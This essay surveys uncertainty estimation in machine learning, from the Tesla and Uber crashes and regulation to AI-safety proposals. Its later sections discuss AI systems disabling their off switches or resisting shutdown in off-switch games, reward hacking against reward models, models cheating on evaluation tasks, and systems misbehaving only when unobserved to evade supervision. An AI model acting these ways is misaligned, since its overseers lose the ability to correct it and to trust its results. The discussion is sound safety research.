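Suppose that in a million trips, the shuttle makes 100 errors that would each end in a collision. The uncertainty estimate flags 90% of them, 80% of these flags come early enough, and the brakes then prevent the collision 90% of the time. The shuttle avoids 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of the collisions, so 35 remain. Flagging 99% of the errors would leave 29. If the estimate still flagged 90% but 95% of the flags came early enough, 23 would remain. If false alarms also make the shuttle brake sharply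 on 1,000 trips and 2% of these stops injure a passenger, they add 20 injuries.

### Papers that mention safety

Jaeger and colleagues noticed that many papers on uncertainty open with medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) begins with the death of a Tesla driver in May 2016. Kendall and Gal write that the car's driver-assistance system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, and that real-time Bayesian deep learning could have prevented the disaster.

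"What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?" tests networks that label the pixels of street scenes and rooms and estimate distances from single photographs. On street scenes, modelling both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 67.1% to 67.5%. Removing the most uncertain pixels improved precision, and epistemic uncertainty rose sharply when a network trained on street scenes was given photographs of rooms. The paper cites a fatal crash in which an assisted driving system mistook the side of a trailer for bright sky, but a trailer on a road looks much more like the training data than a room does, and none of the experiments involves a driving decision.

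The method might also have been too slow. Their network took 150 milliseconds to process an image, but the epistemic estimate needed 50 runs, which often raised the time to about 7.5 seconds. At 74 mph, the speed set on the Tesla, a car travels about 250 metres in that time. Kendall and Gal note that some network designs needed much less extra computation, but they leave real-time epistemic uncertainty to future work. Hardware has improved since then, and some later methods need only one run.

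Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, came closer to testing a decision. They trained networks on handwritten digits, tested them on a mixture of digits and letters, and measured accuracy on the images classified with confidence above each threshold. They suggest passing images below the threshold to a person or a simpler model, but they test neither option and assign no penalty to errors. Ovadia and colleagues also measured accuracy above confidence thresholds and mention that a system could abstain when its confidence is low.

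Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim in *PCS-UQ*, calling trustworthy uncertainty quantification "essential for safety". For numerical predictions, their method discards models that predict poorly, trains the rest on resampled data, and stretches the resulting intervals until they reach the desired coverage. A faster version for image classifiers produced prediction sets 20% smaller than those of standard conformal methods. Coverage and set size don't measure whether smaller sets lead to different decisions. Going from five possible diagnoses to four might spare a patient a biopsy, or the doctor might order the same tests.

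In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2025), Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues survey medical research and hope to improve safety and trust, but they acknowledge that clinical use remains limited. The table compares these papers with one from 2026 and with CoDoC, the system that decides which scans to pass to clinicians.

| Work | Stated motivation | What it measured | Did it test a decision? |
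|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and Gal | A fatal crash and a racist labelling error | Accuracy, calibration, uncertainty on unfamiliar data | No |
| Lakshminarayanan and colleagues | Harm from overconfident errors | Log score, Brier score, accuracy above a threshold | Only a threshold, with no fallback |
| Ovadia and colleagues | Diagnosis, self-driving cars, safe deployment | Accuracy, Brier score and calibration under shift | Only a threshold, with no fallback |
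| Agarwal and colleagues | Safety in high-stakes uses | Coverage, interval width, set size | No |
| Lechuga López and colleagues | Safety and trust in healthcare | Nothing new, since it is a survey | No |
| Sharma and Dutta | Safety for every class of image | Coverage of each class, set size | No |
| CoDoC | Fewer errors in medical screening | False positives, missed cancers, workload | Yes, on past records |

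The first three papers are early and influential, the next three are recent and mention safety prominently, and CoDoC is a contrasting case. They are not a random sample, so they can't show how common the gap is, and there seems to be no systematic count. Lechuga López and colleagues count papers by method, stage of development, medical field and availability of code, but not by whether anyone tested a decision. Devic and colleagues come close in their review of 40 language-model methods, but they examine whether the methods help users, not whether a safety argument is complete. The claim that papers "often" mention safety without testing a decision is therefore a judgement.

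### Two fatal crashes

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash that Kendall and Gal describe. On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, struck a semitrailer that was turning left across a Florida highway, according to the board's report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*. The driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, and neither he nor the car braked.

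The investigators' explanation differs from Kendall and Gal's. According to Automotive Fleet, the investigators found that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path and couldn't do so. Kendall and Gal cite a report from another US agency, the road-safety regulator NHTSA, but NHTSA also considered braking for crossing traffic beyond the system's expected abilities. A high uncertainty estimate for the choice between "trailer" and "sky" would have helped only if the car could respond to it.

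The car could have responded by warning the driver. He had about ten seconds in which he could have seen the truck, so an early warning might have saved him. Automatic braking would have needed a detector with very few false alarms, because a sudden stop at 74 mph is dangerous too.

The NTSB put more weight on a different safeguard, restricting automated systems to the conditions they were designed for. Goldin, in *NTSB Cites Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*, reports its warning that drivers may misuse systems without this restriction. A car could use a map to check whether a road has cross traffic, without any uncertainty estimate. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

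The 2018 Uber crash is a better case for uncertainty estimates. An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The NTSB finished its investigation in November 2019 and described the crash as the first fatal one involving a test vehicle controlled by a developmental automated driving system.

In its accident report, the NTSB found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". With each change, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would enter the car's path. It also didn't allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

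The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty. Uber could have programmed the car to slow down for any object ahead that it couldn't classify consistently. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at about 44 mph, about 50 metres from the collision point. It could have stopped in that distance with roughly half of a car's full braking force.

The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second to avoid sharp stops for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving, and the safety operator was looking at her phone. A better estimate might have helped indirectly by reducing false alarms, which would have given the engineers less reason for the delay. But the car already had useful evidence of its uncertainty, and its designers had not connected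 that evidence to a safe action.

### Construct drift

*On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* (Trivedi and Nord, 2025) uses the term "construct drift" for cases where someone computes uncertainty for one object and uses it to support conclusions about another.

Suppose a laboratory measures a temperature 100 times with an instrument whose random error has a standard deviation of 1 degree. The 95% confidence interval for the true temperature is the average plus or minus 0.2 degrees. The 95% prediction interval for the next reading is the average plus or minus about 2 degrees, because that reading will have its own error. The narrower interval would contain the next reading only about 15% of the time.

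Drift can be harder to notice in machine learning. Trivedi and Nord point to studies of molecules that call the variance between a deep ensemble's members "epistemic uncertainty", although researchers rarely test whether that variance has the right coverage or behaves like a Bayesian posterior. The skin clinic's conformal prediction sets had 90% coverage but missed every malignant lesion, so their coverage was not evidence that they would catch cancers. Similarly, Kendall and Gal open with a claim about a crash, but their experiments concern pixels and distances.

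Trivedi and Nord propose three tests for an uncertainty estimate: whether a theory justifies it, whether it works on data, and whether it fits what is known about the system under study. They also want researchers to state their whole chain of reasoning. For example, researchers might aim to reduce downtime by predicting when a battery will fail, using a conformal interval with 90% coverage on average. Stating this makes it obvious that the reasoning could fail because batteries in use may age differently from those in the test.

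They call construct drift "widespread" but don't count cases, and their classification is too strict in places. One of their tables lists no established Bayesian method for prediction, even though the posterior predictive is one. Using an estimate for a new purpose is legitimate if someone tests it for that purpose. Ensemble disagreement can be good at finding wrong answers without a Bayesian interpretation.

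### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something, and a system is trustworthy if it does what people rely on it to do. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that we should aim to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, rather than simply try to increase trust. According to the NTSB, the Tesla driver in Florida relied too much on Autopilot.

Papers on uncertainty often conflate good uncertainty estimates with greater trust. Lechuga López and colleagues write that knowing how confident a model is improves patients' trust in it. But if the model is poor, an accurate estimate of its uncertainty should make patients trust it less, so a rise in trust is not evidence that the estimate works.

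Calibration is mainly relevant to trustworthiness, and only to part of it. Model C was calibrated but didn't help decide which patient to see first, while CoDoC can work with uncalibrated scores. An estimate can also be more trustworthy than the system it describes. If a shuttle's software correctly estimates a 20% chance that it has misread a junction, passengers have good reason to believe the estimate and to stay off the shuttle.

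The effect of calibration on trust depends on how people read the probabilities. Engineering psychologists use the word "calibration" differently. In an influential 2004 review of trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See use it to mean the match between a person's trust and the automation's abilities. A model can be statistically calibrated while its users' trust is poorly calibrated, for instance if they treat every 70% prediction as a certainty.

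Rudner and Toner (2024) warn in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that uncertainty estimates can create a false sense of confidence, because a model may be confident and wrong about something it has never encountered. Critics of language-model scores worry similarly about errors that a model repeats consistently. Rudner and Toner add that interface design and user training can greatly affect whether the estimates help.

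### What laws and standards ask for

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has several requirements for "high-risk" systems that resemble parts of the safety argument. Providers must identify foreseeable risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must declare the system's accuracy and design it so that people can interpret and override its output and stop the system safely. The Act also warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. None of these provisions requires a confidence score for each prediction. A provider could use one to help people oversee the system, but would still have to show that those people could act on it.

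These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the *National Law Review*, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. In it, NIST asks organisations to show that the remaining risk is within their tolerance and that a system can fail safely, particularly beyond the limits of its knowledge. NIST also asks for "measures of uncertainty" in performance tests. Readers could easily confuse different kinds of uncertainty here. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 test cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 93.6% to 96.4%. This interval measures uncertainty about the model's overall accuracy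 and does not show which future answers will be wrong. NIST comes closer to addressing individual predictions in its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), where one principle is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has sufficient confidence in its output.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) connects uncertainty estimates to actions more directly. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning asks applicants to define the conditions in which a system may operate and to monitor whether it stays within them. It says users should learn about unsafe conditions early enough to respond, and should be trained in what to do when monitoring of the operating conditions or the output's confidence raises a warning.

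In draft guidance from January 2025 on AI in drug applications, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks companies to first define the question that a model will help to answer and the context in which they will use it. They then assess the risk from the model's influence on the decision and the consequences of a wrong decision. For medical devices, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts agreed in 2021 on principles that include testing how well the human and the AI perform together.

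ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the AI system is safe enough. It builds on an older standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't capable enough for the situation, as in the 2016 Tesla crash.

These texts differ in legal force, and the FDA draft concerns evidence about drugs rather than machines in operation. But none of them treats a good calibration score as sufficient evidence of safety.

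### The case for general-purpose estimates

Researchers have a reasonable defence for not testing decisions. A general method may have hundreds of uses, and its inventors can't run a clinical trial or a road test for each. Deep ensembles would probably have spread more slowly if Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had first had to prove that the method made a particular machine safer. Rudner and Toner describe uncertainty methods as add-ons that can provide an additional layer of safety, which is a much weaker claim than saying these methods make a system safe.

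In nuclear engineering, an uncertainty estimate can form part of a complete safety argument. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach called "best estimate plus uncertainty", which dates from the late 1980s and is accepted by the US nuclear regulator. Engineers simulate an accident as realistically as they can, then work out how uncertainty about the inputs affects the result.

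One use is in analysing accidents in which a reactor loses cooling water. The metal tubes around the fuel can then overheat, and US rules limit their temperature to 1,204°C for traditional designs. A common method is to simulate the accident 59 times with randomly drawn inputs and compare the highest temperature with the limit. The chance that all 59 results fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%, so the highest is at or above that percentile with about 95% confidence. If the highest is under the limit, engineers have evidence that the emergency cooling works well enough in at least 95% of the cases the simulation could generate.

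The calculation is useful because the safety case already included the hazard, the limit and the cooling system. Its usefulness also depends on the simulation and the assumed inputs being realistic, so engineers compare their simulations with experiments.

Machine learning is newer to the field. In October 2023, an international task force started a benchmark on predicting critical heat flux, the point at which boiling water stops cooling a surface effectively. The first phase drew 47 submissions from 30 institutions, and the second will include uncertainty estimation. Wu and colleagues had already compared dropout, deep ensembles and Bayesian networks on nuclear simulation data and found that they gave different uncertainty bands. A regulator would therefore need evidence about which band to compare with a safety limit.

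## Uncertainty in proposals for safe advanced AI

Some researchers hope that uncertainty estimates will help people control AI systems far more capable than a skin classifier or a self-driving shuttle bus. In some proposals, a person uses the estimate to decide when to step in. In others, the system's own uncertainty is supposed to make it accept correction or hold back from a dangerous action.

### The argument from dials

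*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) argues that people who monitor an AI system need to know when to trust it and when to override it. If they can't tell, they may defer to it too often and give up too much control. Calibrated probabilities would show them where the system is competent, but the paper considers calibration harder on data unlike the training data.

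In a later list of open problems, Hendrycks and Woodside compare calibrating an AI system to calibrating the dials in a chemical plant. Operators who can't rely on the dials may ignore them and miss a real warning. Hendrycks and Woodside also want systems that represent human values to be uncertain about morality. This uncertainty would make another system less likely to pursue a dubious goal at full strength.

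Despite this argument, they don't rank the problem near the top of their list. On a scale of one to three dots, they give it two for importance, one for neglectedness and two for tractability. Honest AI gets three, three and two. They estimate that calibration has roughly three times as many researchers as anomaly detection. The parts they consider neglected are calibration against adversaries and richer outputs, such as "60% if B happens and 25% if it doesn't".

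They record two criticisms, without necessarily agreeing with them: that calibration helps operators but doesn't make the AI system itself less hazardous, and that many of its benefits are indirect. Both are also true of smoke alarms, so they are reasons to give calibration a lower priority, not to do without it. The comparison with dials has a more serious weakness. A plant's thermometer is separate from the chemicals it measures, while a model's confidence usually comes from the same network as its answer, so one fault can affect both. Even a good dial needs a threshold and a safe action that someone can take in time.

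Hendrycks and Woodside advise safety researchers not to use the Brier score as their main summary of calibration, because it also improves when a model becomes more accurate. They prefer measures such as ECE. Using these measures keeps safety research separate from research that makes models more capable, but Model C, which assigned every lesion the same risk, would have a perfect ECE.

### The off-switch game

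A robot with the goal of fetching coffee can't fetch it once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask whether uncertainty about the goal would remove this reason. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what she prefers. It has three choices:

- act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it
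- propose the action and wait, so that she can allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

Suppose the robot gives the action a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If she knows what she wants and vetoes the action only when it is bad, waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does better by waiting and leaving its off switch alone.

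In general, when the human always chooses correctly,

gain from waiting = the smaller of P(good) × average benefit and P(bad) × average loss.

Here the gain is 4, the smaller of 6 and 4, which is also the difference between 6 and 2. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. But the veto has to depend on what she prefers. If a random power cut stopped the robot half the time, waiting would be worth only 1.

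#### A fallible human

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should wait only if e is below 40%, which is its own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 99% sure should wait only if she is wrong less than 1% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this kind of trade-off. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

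The accuracy required of a person's answers before an AI system will defer to them can be very high. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner, Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and waiting for a perfectly reliable answer is worth 40.5. If her answer misrepresents her preferences more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant should book without asking. The answer could be misleading because the assistant misheard her, or she is lying or deceiving herself. In Neth's example, an assistant facing a 2% error rate loses nothing by listening to her answer, but it will book the hotel whatever she says.

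Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, argue that obedience isn't always desirable. When people make mistakes, a robot that infers what they really want can do better than one that follows every order. They suggest that robots should decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience. Neth agrees that disobedience may be rational from the robot's point of view. But people would then have to trust the robot's prior, and the off-switch game was meant to keep the robot correctable without anyone having to specify its goals perfectly.

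*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) argues that uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its off switch alone when the human is imperfectly rational. This is a good reason not to build systems that are certain of their goals, but it doesn't guarantee that uncertain ones will defer.

#### A wrong prior

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can remove a robot's incentive to obey. In his example, the robot's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. Half the time, an action would reduce the human's reward by 50, but a faulty robot calculates that it is worth 54. The robot therefore takes the action even if she tells it to shut down, and learning more about her preferences doesn't help, because it misinterprets what it learns. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the average reward by 2.5, which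 is more than all the other cases can add to it.

Programming the robot to obey every shutdown command, whatever it calculates, makes the game worth 0.9 on average. But the losses return if the faulty robot can avoid situations where the command works. Carey concludes that safety should depend on something like one small, verified piece of software rather than on a flawless prior and reward function.

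#### Uncertainty that disappears with learning

The robot's incentive to wait also shrinks as it learns. In the example with +10 and −10, the gain from waiting is 4 when the robot is 60% sure that the action is good, 0.1 when it is 99% sure, and zero when it is certain. Critics call this the problem of "fully updated deference". A robot that expects to learn a lot by continuing to run may also have a reason to resist shutdown now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem, in which a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

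Defenders reply that if the prior includes the human's true preferences and the robot updates correctly, a fully informed robot will be right, and switching it off would be a mistake. They say the real problem is a wrong prior. They seem to be correct, but they concede much of the objection, because people want an off switch mainly in case the designers got something wrong. The clinic that ruled out malignancy rates above 40% became more confident in a wrong answer as it collected data. A robot with a similar flaw would have less and less reason to accept correction.

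Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches that of a correct Bayesian update. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers who make it more uncertain than the evidence justifies also make it less effective. The researchers therefore recommend accurate uncertainty, which shrinks as the robot learns.

#### Private information

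The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a human wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the AI knows whether the code it has is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

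| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she should allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Under the best policy, the AI therefore acts without asking her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they share the same payoff.

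Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or the AI less, sometimes makes the AI defer less often, not more. Limited communication can have the same effect. If the AI can pass on everything it has observed, the human can safely make every decision, but such full communication may be unrealistic when the AI processes far more data than the human could read.

Neth adds that some agents have a reason to avoid information. Good's theorem, which says that free information never makes a decision worse on average, assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. It can fail for agents that give extra weight to the worst case, or that use credal sets instead of single probabilities. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more broadly that, across a class of problems that includes shutting down and tampering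 with rewards, no single numerical reward can satisfy all five usual criteria for accepting correction.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers already train language models on an uncertain estimate of what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward. If this training continues past some point, the predicted reward keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

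A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail in this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that training can concentrate on answers whose rewards the model overestimates. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus the reward model's error, and the two are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. If a developer generates 1,000 answers and picks the one with the highest score, its score will average about 4.6, and half of that will be error. Averaging the scores of five reward models reduces the error's share to a sixth if their errors are independent, but has no effect if all five make the same errors.

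*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table shows the score each method gives three invented answers, where the third method subtracts half the variance.

| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − ½ × variance |
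|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Bad, but fools one model | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Bad, but fools all five | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

The answer that one model overrates ranks above the good answer under the mean, but not under the two cautious rules. The answer that every model overrates ranks above the good answer under all three rules.

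Coste and colleagues measured over-optimisation without paying thousands of human judges by using a reward model with 7 billion weights as the "true" standard. They trained ensembles of five much smaller models on its preferences, in some cases with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong to imitate human disagreement. In one test, they generated up to 12,500 answers per question and kept the one with the highest combined score. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles improved final quality by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The cautious rules showed no over-optimisation in this test, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

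When they used reinforcement learning instead, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and quality fell.

These are large improvements, but the members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and the order of their training data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles generalised better when their members came from separate pretraining runs. Even these ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because sometimes all the members made similar errors. Pretraining several models also takes far more compute than fine-tuning several copies of one.

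Later work has mostly clarified these limits. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from one formula,

cautious reward = −β log E[exp(−r / β)],

where r is the uncertain reward, E is the average over its possible values, and β sets how cautious the rule is. As β becomes large, the result approaches the mean, and as β approaches zero it approaches the lowest score. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The formula clarifies what each rule assumes, but it can only be as good as the distribution of rewards that goes into it.

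According to *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles remain the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, although researchers have also tried Laplace approximations and models that predict a variance. Some researchers save compute by giving one shared network several output layers, but *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of low-rank adapters worked better.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) stresses that using different seeds or models doesn't guarantee different errors. It describes an earlier experiment by Gleave and Irving, in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. Choosing new comparisons by that uncertainty was no better than choosing them at random. They attributed this partly to the ensemble's members being too similar, because all were fine-tuned from the same language model.

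*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a language model close to the original model while training it on stored data can amplify reward hacking when the model later learns from its own new answers, because these may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Researchers often assume that this caution makes the model behave more safely.

### A bound on the probability of harm

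A cautious reward rule makes a doubtful action less attractive but doesn't measure how dangerous the action is. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a separate system, called a guardrail, that would calculate an upper bound on the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if the bound were too high.

Suppose three theories about the world are consistent with the data so far.

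| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9% | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 50% |

The posterior predictive probability of harm is 0.68%, which might look acceptable. But if the third theory is true, the real probability is 50%. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for the most dangerous theory that is still plausible. To decide what counts as plausible, they use the fact that a correct theory is unlikely to lose almost all its posterior probability. With probability at least 1 − δ,

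posterior of the true theory ≥ δ × prior of the true theory

at every point in time. The reason resembles Dawid's proof about calibration. If the true theory generates the data, the expected value of 1 divided by its posterior never increases, and a standard result called Ville's inequality limits the chance that such a quantity ever becomes very large.

If the true theory had a prior of at least 10% and δ is 5%, the guardrail must check every theory with a posterior of at least 0.5%. The third theory meets this threshold, so the bound is 50% and the guardrail blocks the action. If new data reduced that theory's posterior to 0.3%, the bound would fall to 1%.

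The calculation requires the posterior probability of every relevant theory, the probability of harm under each, and a search for the worst one. It also assumes that someone has defined harm precisely, that the true theory is among those considered, and that its prior probability is at least some known value. If the true theory is missing from the set, the bound can fail completely.

A rich set of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it also makes the guardrail more cautious. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, its prior might be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the guardrail could ignore very few theories until it had a lot of data. Ordinary data may not help with an action nobody has tried. Two theories can agree on everything observed so far but differ on whether the new action is catastrophic, in which case the guardrail would keep blocking it.

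#### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025), Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to give probabilities. People could use the system for research or as a guardrail for AI agents.

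The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) includes the idea in its research agenda. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* explains that the system would treat the truth of a statement as an unobserved variable, so that users could ask for the probability that the statement is true rather than the probability that a person would say it. The two can differ because people repeat misconceptions in the text that ordinary language models learn from.

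A central part of the proposal is to replace ordinary reinforcement learning with generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. Suppose three explanations fit the data with weights of 6, 3 and 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to converge on the first. A well-trained GFlowNet produces them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, so it keeps the unlikely explanation that might predict harm. If each weight is the explanation's prior multiplied by its likelihood, the network samples from the posterior without calculating the integral that makes Bayesian inference so difficult for neural networks.

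UK AISI cites progress on components rather than on a complete system. For example, Mahfoud and colleagues used a GFlowNet in 2025 to update a prior over decision trees, which are far simpler than theories about the world written in ordinary language. The agenda's open problems include choosing the prior and testing whether the system's answers are more trustworthy than those of existing models. Researchers also have no efficient way to check how closely a large GFlowNet matches the distribution it should sample from. This is a serious gap for a guardrail because the proof assumes the correct posterior, and a network that missed one dangerous theory could give a bound that was much too low.

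Another part of the agenda would make a model's reasoning easier to check by breaking it into numbered claims with formal definitions and explicit links. A person or program could then examine each step and see how uncertainty about one claim affects the conclusion.

### Uncertainty in safety evaluations

Developers also use tests to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and the results are uncertain. The most familiar source of uncertainty is the limited number of tests. If a model misbehaves once in 10 million requests, 100,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing it. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about 3 in 100,000, or about 3,000 failures in 100 million requests.

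UK AISI wants better methods for estimating such small probabilities. It cites work by Wu and Hilton (2025) on outputs too rare to find by random sampling. Its main concern is a system that tries to evade supervision by misbehaving only when it expects supervisors to miss it. The limit of 3 in 100,000 wouldn't apply to such a system, because the limit is valid only if the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will encounter in use.

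The scoring rule can affect a model's measured success rate more than the number of tasks does. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 20 and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the evaluator leaves those tasks out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The usual 95% confidence interval for the first figure is about 50% to 70%, which excludes the other two. More tasks would narrow the interval, but the evaluator would still have to decide how to count cheating.

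The same problem arises when an evaluator estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Suppose the estimate is 10 hours if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 60 hours if they exclude the tasks on which the model cheated, and 200 hours if they count cheating as success. An interval of 5 to 20 hours around the first estimate would exclude the other two.

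The interval describes the uncertainty under one scoring rule, much as a Bayesian posterior describes uncertainty within one model. A developer that planned extra precautions for horizons above 50 hours would take them under two of the scoring rules but not under the third. Which rule to use depends on what the developer wants to measure. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if it wants to know how much useful work the model can do. But if it is worried about what the model could achieve by breaking the rules, some of the cheating may be evidence of that ability.
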